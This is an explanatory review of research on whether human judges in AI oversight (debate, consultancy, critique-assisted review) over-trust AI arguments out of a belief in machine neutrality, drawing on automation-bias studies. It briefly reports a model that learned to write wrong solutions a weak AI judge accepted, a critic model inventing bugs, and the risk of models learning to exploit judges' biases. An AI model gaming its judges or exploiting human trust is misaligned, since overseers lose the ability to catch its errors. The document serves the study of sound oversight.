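# Belief in machine neutrality among human judges of AI arguments

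## Human judges, AI arguments and the belief that machines are neutral

Several methods for supervising artificial intelligence depend on a human judge, a person who decides whether to accept an answer, argument, criticism or verdict from an AI system. These methods are part of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise systems that know or can do more than they do. Some judges may believe that a machine has no bias or motive and takes no side. If that belief makes them check a machine's arguments less carefully, they could approve errors that they would have caught in a person's. Experiments so far have produced conflicting results on whether this happens.

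*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) includes the transcript of one such judgment. The judge was assessing a true claim, that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the coronavirus, and at first rated it true with a confidence of 75 out of 100. The language model GPT-4o had instructions to argue that the claim was false. Over three rounds, the judge asked sensible questions, including whether air conditioners simply recirculate air that may contain the virus. The model agreed that they do, but replied that this need not spread infection. The judge finally rated the claim false with a confidence of 100, explaining, "I agree with AI, otherwise the spread of covid would have been worst".

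That sentence doesn't explain why the judge trusted the AI. The judge may have thought the model was impartial or expert, or may have liked its conclusion. The researchers had recruited this judge as a covid sceptic, and the judge had just remarked that the spread of covid was overrated. In about half of the 140 sessions where the AI argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge gave that answer up. But the judges weren't following the AI blindly, since they changed their minds more often when it argued for the truth, with about three quarters of those who started out wrong switching to the right answer.

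### Why developers need human judges

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if people can't tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

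AI systems now do some of the judging, and they too can be misled. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the only judge. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate between AI systems raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while weaker AI judges gained in some settings and lost in others.

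This does not make people better judges in general. In the covid study, AI judges with human-like personas scored 78.5 percent after a debate, against 70.1 percent for people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives what is probably the best argument for using both human and AI judges. Its AI fact-checker scored 87.7 percent overall, against 80.6 percent for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 statements where the AI had low confidence, the human raters did better, with 71.3 percent against 60.5. A human judge is useful where humans and machines err on different cases, and that advantage disappears if the human simply copies the machine.

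### What the judge sees and decides

**Debate.** Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. Michael and colleagues tested the idea with skilled human debaters standing in for future AI, on questions about a story that the judge could not read. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story. After every round the judge put a probability on each answer and chose whether to stop. The judge's score was

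log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops at once with 50 percent on each answer scores −1. Two more rounds and 90 percent on the right answer give about −0.25, but 90 percent on the wrong answer gives about −3.4, so the rule makes a confident mistake far more costly than further checking. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, leave the judge less freedom: six turns about a detective story, in a fixed order, and then a choice between two suspects.

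In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge, who may question it, decides whether to accept that answer. Experimenters usually assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this setup as a worst case of training on human feedback. A belief in machine neutrality could plausibly do the most damage here, because no opponent reminds the judge that the consultant has a side. A debate makes the sides obvious, though a judge might still assume that each AI reports its evidence fairly.

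In critique-assisted review, the judge examines a piece of work with the help of an AI's list of possible flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) starts from the observation that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors for OpenAI reviewed code, spending around fifty minutes on each example. Some received a review form that a critic model had filled in, with each comment attached to a quoted passage. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. The critic sometimes invented bugs, though nobody had told it to mislead anyone.

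In red-teaming, a team deliberately tries to make an AI misbehave, and an adjudicator decides whether it succeeded and how serious the result is. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in which 495 participants filed 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, an open language model. A panel with a log of every prompt and output assessed whether each reported flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. Harm was often a judgment call, because the same output could be dangerous for one user and harmless for another.

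Researchers now often use software to judge whether a model's output is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 39 used safety classifiers, 35 used language models as judges and 13 used human annotators. Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated evaluators on identical outputs and got different verdicts, partly because some evaluators counted anything short of a refusal as harmful and others counted only output that could plausibly hurt someone. An automated verdict therefore depends on someone's definition of harm, and people who believe the verdict is neutral are unlikely to ask whose definition it uses.

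### Neutral, competent, or usually right

Belief in machine neutrality is the belief that a machine has no bias, motive or side, while belief in machine competence is the belief that it is accurate or expert. People often treat the two as one. The MIT researcher Gosline did so in an interview with Omier, in *Regaining Consciousness*, saying that we often assume machines are "rational, objective, and impartial". Psychologists call the general habit the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people credit a source with the supposed virtues of machines because it is a machine. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, list both "expert" and "fair" among the descriptions that make it up, so a person's faith in machines can rest on either. Knowing that a particular model is usually right differs from both beliefs because it concerns the model's track record, which a judge can know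 without any view on why the model does well.

Suppose an AI adviser tells a judge that a lease allows the landlord to keep a tenant's deposit, and quotes three clauses. A judge who thinks the adviser is neutral but clumsy will reread those clauses to check that it understood them, but won't look for a fourth clause in the tenant's favour, assuming a neutral source would have mentioned it. A judge who thinks the adviser is expert but biased will trust its reading of the legal terms and search the rest of the lease for whatever it left out. A judge who knows only that the adviser gets nine leases in ten right may not read the lease at all.

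Suppose the judges then learn that the landlord's company set up the adviser. Those who trusted it because they thought it was neutral have lost their reason for trusting it. The disclosure doesn't change the adviser's expertise, and its track record may or may not carry over to a case where its owner has a stake. An experimenter can use a disclosure like this to find out which belief the judges' trust depends on. An experiment that changes only how good the AI seems can't show whether they trust it because they think it is neutral.

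### Four links between the belief and a wrong verdict

A judge's scrutiny is observable checking: time spent, sources opened, questions asked and flaws found. Deference is adopting the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it right. A judge can do both. The judge in the air-conditioning session asked good questions for three rounds but then seems to have deferred.

The worry about neutrality is a chain of four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false.

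1. *The judge holds the belief.* Support would come from judges who rate machines as less partisan than people, on questions that ask about bias separately from accuracy. The claim is in trouble if judges see no difference, or suspect machines more. Woods (2022), in *Robophobia*, argues that people are in fact biased against nonhuman deciders, and if that is true of the people who judge AI arguments, the chain may break here.

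2. *An AI source activates it.* People hold plenty of beliefs that they don't apply to the page in front of them. The cleanest test gives two groups the same text, tells one that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did, and asks how impartial it seems. The AI label should raise the rating, most of all among people who already thought machines neutral. If it makes no difference, or puts readers on their guard, that counts against the claim.

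3. *Scrutiny falls.* Judges who think they are reading a machine should open fewer sources, ask fewer questions or miss more planted flaws. The drop should also shrink when an experimenter weakens the belief in neutrality and leaves the belief in competence alone. A higher trust rating is weak evidence, since a person can trust a source and still check it. Equal checking under both labels would refute the claim for that task.

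4. *Wrong verdicts increase.* Less checking does no harm where the argument is sound, or where the judge could not have found the flaw anyway. Support requires tasks with known answers on which judges accept more of the AI's wrong arguments. If they accept more of its correct arguments too, the experimenter has to report both. A finding that errors stay level despite less checking, perhaps because an opposing debater exposes the flaws, would refute this claim while leaving the other three standing.

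A study could find that an AI label directly increases wrong verdicts and still provide little evidence that judges believe machines are neutral, because a belief that machines are competent would produce the same result. The following sections assess each experiment and case against these four links.

### Why the failure could stay hidden

A judge who accepts everything from a model that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, and will look like a careful reader. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of such deference in data from an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where people who conversed with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This pattern fits a strategy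 of answering when you know and deferring when you don't, which can beat both the model and people alone without anyone evaluating an argument, though it may also be that harder questions led to longer conversations. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater whom the AI has "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of having a human there.

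Adding more judges would not necessarily reveal the problem. Independent mistakes tend to average out over many judgments, but a belief that most judges share produces systematic error that repeats. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, treats systematic human error in training signals as the central problem and lists limited attention and cognitive biases among its causes. Training can then make the error worse. Saunders and colleagues warned that a model might learn to give answers that look good but are flawed in ways that exploit human biases. If judges are less careful whenever a text sounds even-handed, training on their verdicts will reward models for sounding that way.

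Asking judges about their beliefs is of limited help. "I agree with AI" may be an honest and complete account of what that judge was aware of thinking. Asking about bias before the verdict can change the behaviour under study, so Liu and colleagues waited until participants had chosen a suspect. Asking afterwards avoids that problem but can lead people to construct a reason they didn't have at the time.

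### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid and give too little weight to evidence against it. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a code reviewer keeps a bug that the critic model invented. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a reviewer overlooks a real bug that is not on the critic's list. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors often deleted the critic's comments, which is some protection against invented bugs. The contractors added comments of their own less often, which could mean that they had stopped looking or that the critic had missed little.

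Automation bias is a behaviour, and belief in a machine's neutrality is only one of its possible causes. People may also defer to a machine because they believe it is competent, or because checking its output takes effort. Jain and colleagues note that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between that effort and the benefit of checking.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, whoever supplies it. Recchia and colleagues explain that it can merge with automation bias when a judge already believes the model is highly competent and so expects its answer to be right. In other cases an experimenter can separate the two biases by reversing what the AI argues. The judge in the air-conditioning session thought the danger of covid was overrated and accepted an AI's argument that one route of infection was unproven. If the AI had argued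 that the danger was greater than people supposed, automation bias would have inclined the judge to agree, while confirmation bias would have inclined the judge to resist.

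## How researchers measured belief in machines

Much of the evidence that people think machines are neutral comes from research on news and websites. The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed the machine heuristic in 2008. In the original version, which Waddell (2025) quotes in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*, people assume that a machine that chose a news story must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". On this theory, readers should see less bias in news written by software than in news written by people.

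Later researchers kept the name but often measured a different belief, such as that machines are secure or accurate. So what a study shows about neutrality depends on which statements participants were asked to agree or disagree with.

### The airline-booking experiment

In *Machine Heuristic: When We Trust Computers More than Humans with Our Personal Information*, Sundar and Kim (2019) asked 160 people to buy a plane ticket online through a chat agent, either a human or a machine. After returning the flight details, the agent asked for a credit card number, and participants reported whether they intended to give it. Sundar and Kim also used participants' responses to five statements about interacting with machines to measure how strongly each person believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans.

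On average, participants were more willing to give the number to the machine. People who already had a strong belief in machines were more willing to disclose to the machine than people with a weak one, but the two groups did not differ when the agent was human. Sundar explains in Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* that the type of agent made no difference to people who did not hold the belief.

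Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of one thing (the agent) depends on another (the belief). A simple model of a person's willingness to disclose, D, is

D = a + bM + cB + d(M × B),

where M is 1 for a machine agent and 0 for a human one, and B is the strength of the belief, starting from 0 for someone who doesn't hold it. Here b is the machine's advantage among non-believers, c is the extra willingness of believers to disclose to a human, and d is the further effect of combining a believer with a machine. Sundar and Kim's results fit a model in which b and c are close to zero and d is positive.

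The average effect alone would have fitted several other explanations. If people were simply used to typing card numbers into automated forms, non-believers should favour the machine too, which would raise b. If believers were simply willing to give their details to anyone, that would raise c. The interaction counts against both explanations, although a study of 160 people could easily miss a modest effect of either kind.

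The average also depends on how many believers are in the sample. Suppose everyone's willingness is 3 on a seven-point scale, except that believers who meet a machine score 5. If half the participants are believers, the machine's average advantage is one point. If only one in ten is a believer, the advantage falls to 0.2, and a small study would probably report no difference. So when an experiment finds that an AI label has no average effect on judges, a minority of them may still be relying heavily on the label.

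Sundar and Kim measured participants' belief in machines rather than assigning it, so believers may have differed from other participants in ways that affected only their dealings with machines, such as having more experience with automated booking. The experiment also doesn't show which belief influenced participants. Thinking that a machine will store a card number securely is a belief about competence. But Penn State suggests that people may also think machines don't gossip or have designs on their data, which is a belief about motive and much closer to neutrality. The experiment is still decent evidence that people hold favourable beliefs about machines and that encountering a machine activates them.

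### What the later scales ask

Yang and Sundar developed a tested scale to replace such improvised measures. They first asked 270 people open-ended questions and wrote possible items based on the answers and their own definition of the heuristic. They then had another 448 people respond to those items and looked for groups of answers that rose and fell together. Finally, they surveyed another 411 people to check whether the same groups appeared. They ended up with a seven-item scale and six groups of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

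The seven items are meant to reflect a single underlying belief, so a person who agrees strongly with one should tend to agree with the rest. The six groups of descriptions each cover a part of that belief, and the parts need not go together, since someone can easily think that machines are expert but unfair.

Only "fair" is close to neutrality, and the match is loose, because a fair judge can have opinions and a source with no opinions can still treat people unfairly. "Expert" and "efficient" are about performance. "Rigid" could matter for either belief, because a rigid machine applies the same rule to everyone, which looks impartial, but can't make an exception for an unusual case, which makes it a worse judge. "Complex" and "superfluous" have no obvious bearing on bias or accuracy. Yang and Sundar also introduce the concept as an assumption that machines perform better than people. A high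 score therefore doesn't show that a judge thinks machines are neutral.

An earlier and much rougher measure shows how loosely these beliefs can hang together. Oh and Park (2022), in *Are You Aware of What You Are Watching?*, measured trust in machines with three statements: that machines are more objective than humans, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions don't harm others. Only the statement about objectivity is directly about neutrality. Oh and Park report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.56 for the three statements. Alpha measures how consistently people respond to a set of items, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. For k items that vary by similar amounts,

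α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between pairs of items. With three items, an alpha of 0.56 implies a correlation of only about 0.3. Oh and Park's four items on whether the system was an expert recommender had an alpha of 0.89, which implies a correlation of about 0.67. Participants had a fairly coherent view of the system's expertise, but someone who thought machines objective was only slightly more likely to think them ethical or harmless.

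One result of their experiment conflicts with the airline study. They gave 89 people in South Korea the same list of 14 recommended videos, half of which contained inappropriate material such as fake news, hate speech or instructions for making guns with a 3D printer. Participants who thought an AI had chosen the videos rated the recommendations more favourably (4.18 out of 7) than those who thought a human expert had (3.62). Within the AI group, however, people with more trust in machines gave lower ratings. Oh and Park suggest that these people were disappointed because they had expected videos suited to their tastes, but everyone received the same list. If that is right, a judge who believes in machines might turn against an AI once it visibly fails. The small sample and poor scale make this weak evidence, but it's a reason not to assume that people who believe in machines will always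 accept their output.

### The belief that machines lack judgment

People also hold unflattering stereotypes about machines. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied how people react to automated content moderation, in which software decides which posts to remove. They distinguish a positive machine heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. People who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines. Fear of AI, political ideology and heavy, confident use of technology also helped predict which heuristic a person applied. Some judges may therefore trust an AI mainly because they have a low opinion of humans.

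In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults headlines in simulated social media posts, some labelled as checked by an AI and others by humans. The fact-checker either cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no explanation. Participants trusted the AI and human fact-checkers about equally. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, they assumed the AI was objective and accurate but also distrusted it for lacking human judgment, and the two views offset each other. They thought AI was better at spotting telltale signs in a text, and humans better at piecing together evidence from several sources.

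The tasks that judges face in AI oversight differ in the same way. Deciding who won a debate means weighing pieces of evidence against each other, which people seem to think machines do badly. Marking an output as harmful, as an automated classifier does, looks more like spotting red flags. If these attitudes carry over, judges may be warier of an AI's argument than of its verdict on a red-team attack, even when the same model produced both. This is still a guess, because nobody in the fact-checking study judged an argument at length.

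Thinking a machine unbiased doesn't always lead people to trust it. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but thought the AI journalists were less biased. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, a study of 480 participants by Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), fact-checks from an AI triggered a stronger machine heuristic than those from a human, yet participants thought the AI's checks were of lower quality and felt more negative about them. A judge who sees an AI label may well consider an argument neutral but still not think it very good.

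### Do people now think chatbots are neutral?

General opinion polls about AI are of little use for measuring belief in machine neutrality. In a February 2026 poll (YouGov, 2026), 58 percent of Americans said they trusted AI little or not at all. But someone may distrust AI because it makes things up, because it threatens jobs or because the companies behind it have too much power, and still think that a chatbot is neutral in an argument about tax policy. A satisfied user may also think that a chatbot leans left or right.

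Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, asked about bias more directly. They showed 233 people a short factual tweet, accurate or inaccurate, from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants rated the source's objectivity, bias and accuracy separately. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the source as more objective, more accurate and less biased. But across the whole sample, ratings of the human and AI sources did not differ significantly. A difference appeared only among strong believers, in an analysis the researchers added after the main results.

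That looks like the interaction in the airline study, but the analysis was unplanned and needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Jung and colleagues emphasise that the heuristic seems to be becoming less sensitive to whether a source is human or AI. The scale may now partly measure how trusting people are in general. Ratings of accuracy and bias both improved with belief in the heuristic, so the study doesn't show which would matter to a judge. A sample of this size also can't establish what share of the public thinks chatbots are neutral.

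Interviews come closer to the behaviour that worries oversight researchers. In *When the source is a bot*, a dozen users of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, relied on what the researchers classed as the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective than people. One participant said, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave". The researchers did not see the heuristic when participants used Google, where they scrolled through the results and chose which to open. Not checking the chatbot's sources is a real lapse in scrutiny, but participants' explanations were mostly not about neutrality. One said that the technology "knows everything", which is a belief in competence. The chatbot's design may also explain some of the difference, since it gives a finished answer, while a search page makes the user pick a source.

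People can also miss obvious bias. The news report *PSU study people trust AI more than they should* describes an experiment in which participants saw the training data for a system that recognises emotions. All the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black, yet participants generally failed to notice the racial bias. Sundar attributes this to the belief that machines are objective and neutral. That belief may partly explain the result, but Sundar also says participants were thinking about whether the faces looked happy or sad and not about race. They might therefore have missed the same pattern in photographs sorted by a person.

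### From a credit card to an argument

Someone buying a plane ticket has to predict what the agent will do with a card number and has almost nothing to inspect, while a judge of AI arguments can read the argument and often check quotations and ask questions. With so much other evidence, a belief about machines may matter less to the judge. But it may matter more, because checking takes effort and the judge can use the belief as an excuse to skip it. The airline study can't settle this because it didn't measure checking or mistakes.

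The technology has also changed since Sundar's original idea, which was about machines that selected news stories, and since the 2019 agent, which retrieved flights and asked for payment. A modern chatbot argues, apologises and changes its position when a user objects, so people may no longer think of it as the impersonal machine that the heuristic describes. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) therefore doubt that the older findings fully apply to chatbots, even though the heuristic did predict belief change among participants who were told they were talking to an AI.

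Sundar and Kim's design is still useful. An experimenter could measure belief in neutrality and belief in competence with separate questions, then some days later compare how judges check the same argument under a human and an AI label. If the worry about neutrality is right, judges who think machines are unbiased will find fewer flaws under the AI label than judges who think machines are equally competent but less neutral. If belief in competence explains the whole difference, warning judges that an AI may favor one side is unlikely to make them check more carefully.

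## Operators and doctors who followed a faulty aid

Unlike the airline-booking study, research on automation bias counts people's mistakes. Researchers give people an automated aid, make it fail on certain cases, and see how often people follow it anyway. Students in a flight simulator, radiologists and online workers have all followed faulty aids in such experiments, often with the correct information in front of them, but it is much less clear why they did so.

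### Students in a flight simulator

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed one button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that was meant to show which button to press at each event. The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

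Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Carelessness or a difficult task can't easily explain the missed events, since students with the same instruments and no aid caught almost all of them.

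The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the disparity as a warning about modern cockpits. In the NASA report, though, this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 and students without it to 83.68. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it worked and cost about 0.52 per event when it failed. If those rates held, it would break even when the share of faulty events, f, satisfied

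0.13(1 − f) = 0.52f,

which gives f = 0.2. An aid that failed less often than one time in five would leave these students better off, even though they followed most of its wrong instructions. The exact figure belongs to this simulator, but a judge of AI arguments faces the same trade-off. Deferring could work well with an AI that is nearly always right and badly in a consultancy experiment, where the AI usually argues for the wrong answer half the time.

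In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found that a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, so the pairs should have done much better. Each partner may have left the watching to the other or to the aid. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through, which probably distracted them.

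Skitka then tested whether people prefer information from a computer when they can see the alternative just as easily. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and they chose which engine to shut down. Each student made 18 choices with different reliabilities. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, and the average was 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

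Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than reading and then discounting them. The scenarios are evidence against a general preference for computers, but they are a weak test of belief in machine neutrality because a gauge is also a machine. The average also hid differences between people in the aircraft scenario, where one group leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

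### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising breast findings. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

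| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. But the study had no group that worked without suggestions, so the 60-point gap between inexperienced readers' scores with correct and wrong suggestions combines the help from the correct ones with the harm from the wrong ones. If these readers would have scored 60 percent alone, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their score by about 40 points and correct ones raised it by about 20.

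Reading times fell as the experiment went on, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The radiologists may have checked less as they came to trust the system, or they may just have got quicker with practice.

The study is several years old, and its AI was simulated. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI's error rate, 12 in 40, is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The study is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

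Later experiments have included readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm in the same cases. Very experienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

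Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent of the cancers without the AI and 39 percent with it. These cases are comparable to the simulator's unannounced events. The sample was small and contained unusually many AI errors.

People can follow an aid's mistakes and still benefit from it overall if the mistakes are rare enough. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

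### Do people who like AI miss more of its errors?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a figure that was right "according to the AI", and participants marked the figure correct or incorrect. Everyone reviewed ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

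A week before the task, only 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong figures, even after Beck and colleagues allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But people who like AI may also differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how well they check a table.

Sceptics were more accurate overall as well, but the large number of wrong figures probably helped them. Let w be the share of suggestions that are wrong, u the share of wrong suggestions a person accepts, and o the share of correct suggestions the person rejects. Then

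accuracy = 1 − wu − (1 − w)o.

Here w was 4/7, so someone who accepted every figure would have scored 43 percent and someone who rejected every figure 57 percent. With an AI that was wrong one time in ten, those scores would be 90 and 10 percent. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, so their advantage in accuracy could shrink or reverse with a better AI. Their lower rate of missed errors is more relevant than their accuracy to a judge facing an AI that is trying to mislead.

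The survey measured general favourability towards AI, not belief in its neutrality. Novotny, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence*, designed the survey's six questions to capture a single overall attitude to AI. A person might score highly because they think AI is accurate, useful or impartial. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people who like AI miss more of its errors, but it is not evidence that people who believe AI is neutral miss more of them.

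Many of the misses may also have had little to do with trust. Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. Someone who accepts a wrong figure because the rules are confusing isn't necessarily deferring to the AI. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, which fits the idea that many were already trying, although the bonus was only 75 pence. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't measure how many of these mistakes people would have made anyway.

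### Competing explanations

The most obvious explanation for automation bias is that people believe the aid is competent. If so, people should defer more to an aid with a better record, and novices should defer more than experts because they have less reason to trust their own judgment. The mammogram and aneurysm results fit the prediction about novices, as does *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainee radiologists. When seeing the AI's output changed trainees' confidence in a rating but not the rating itself, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

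Belief in the aid's competence explains the simulator results less well. Students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, and they knew that the gauges were never wrong. Anyone who compared the aid with a gauge should have followed the gauge. Belief in the aid's competence might explain why students didn't look at the gauges, but it can't easily explain why they would overrule a gauge they had read.

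If workload causes the errors, they should increase when other tasks compete for attention and decrease when someone shares the work. The students in the simulator were busy, but those without an aid had the same tasks and missed almost nothing, so workload can't be the whole explanation. Pairs did no better than people working alone, although the co-pilots' other work makes this a poor test. Students with the aid were also no better at the joystick task, as they might have been if the aid had freed up their attention. Workload may still matter in combination with an aid, because busy people have a reason to hand over some of the checking.

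Another explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with the aid. If so, those who think of checking as the aid's job should make the most errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility did follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and miss more unannounced events (0.44). But they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been making excuses for mistakes they had noticed. Similarly, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that professional pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors.

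People may also follow an aid because it saves effort. If so, they should accept more wrong suggestions when disagreeing takes more work, whatever they think of the source. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring a random half of participants to supply the correct value whenever they rejected one of the AI's figures. This half rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy was no worse, at 68 percent against 66 for the other half. Skitka's scenarios also fit this explanation, since people showed no preference for the computer when reading the gauges took no effort.

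The four explanations can all be true at once. A busy reviewer who thinks an aid is competent has a good excuse to save effort, and may then feel that any mistake is partly the aid's fault.

If people instead defer because they believe the machine is neutral, they should defer most on questions where a human adviser might have a motive to mislead them, and less once they learn that the machine's owner has a stake, as in the lease example. None of the three main experiments isolates the effect of this belief. A warning about a fuel gauge doesn't favor any political or commercial interest, and the mammography study did not vary whether anyone stood to gain from a higher rating. Beck and colleagues had a more suitable task, because companies have an obvious interest in understating their emissions, but their experiment did not vary who had made the AI. They could have told half the participants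 that the company had supplied it, and then checked whether those participants caught more errors.

These experiments also didn't compare the aid with a person giving the same advice, but some medical researchers have since done so. In an experiment described by Sánchez, doctors received the same incorrect advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. This suggests that much of what looks like automation bias is a more general tendency to follow advice when uncertain.

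In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if it came from the AI, which is the opposite of what the worry about neutrality would predict. The AI and the human readers made different mistakes, so the AI's may just have been easier to spot, but the study gives no sign that radiologists were less critical of a machine.

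### When people rely on algorithms too little

People don't always favour automated advice. Psychologists use "algorithm appreciation" for the tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, and "algorithm aversion" for giving it less. Reviewing earlier research, Beck and colleagues report that the balance depends partly on the difficulty of the task, how much people know about AI, and what they have seen the algorithm do. People rely on it more after it has performed well, especially if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. They turn against it after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than humans overall.

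Beck and colleagues did not find this effect of early mistakes in their own experiment. Half the participants began with three wrong figures and half with three correct ones, but the two groups then performed about equally well on the other seven, possibly because participants had to spot the early errors themselves. An AI's mistakes won't make a judge more careful if the judge doesn't notice them.

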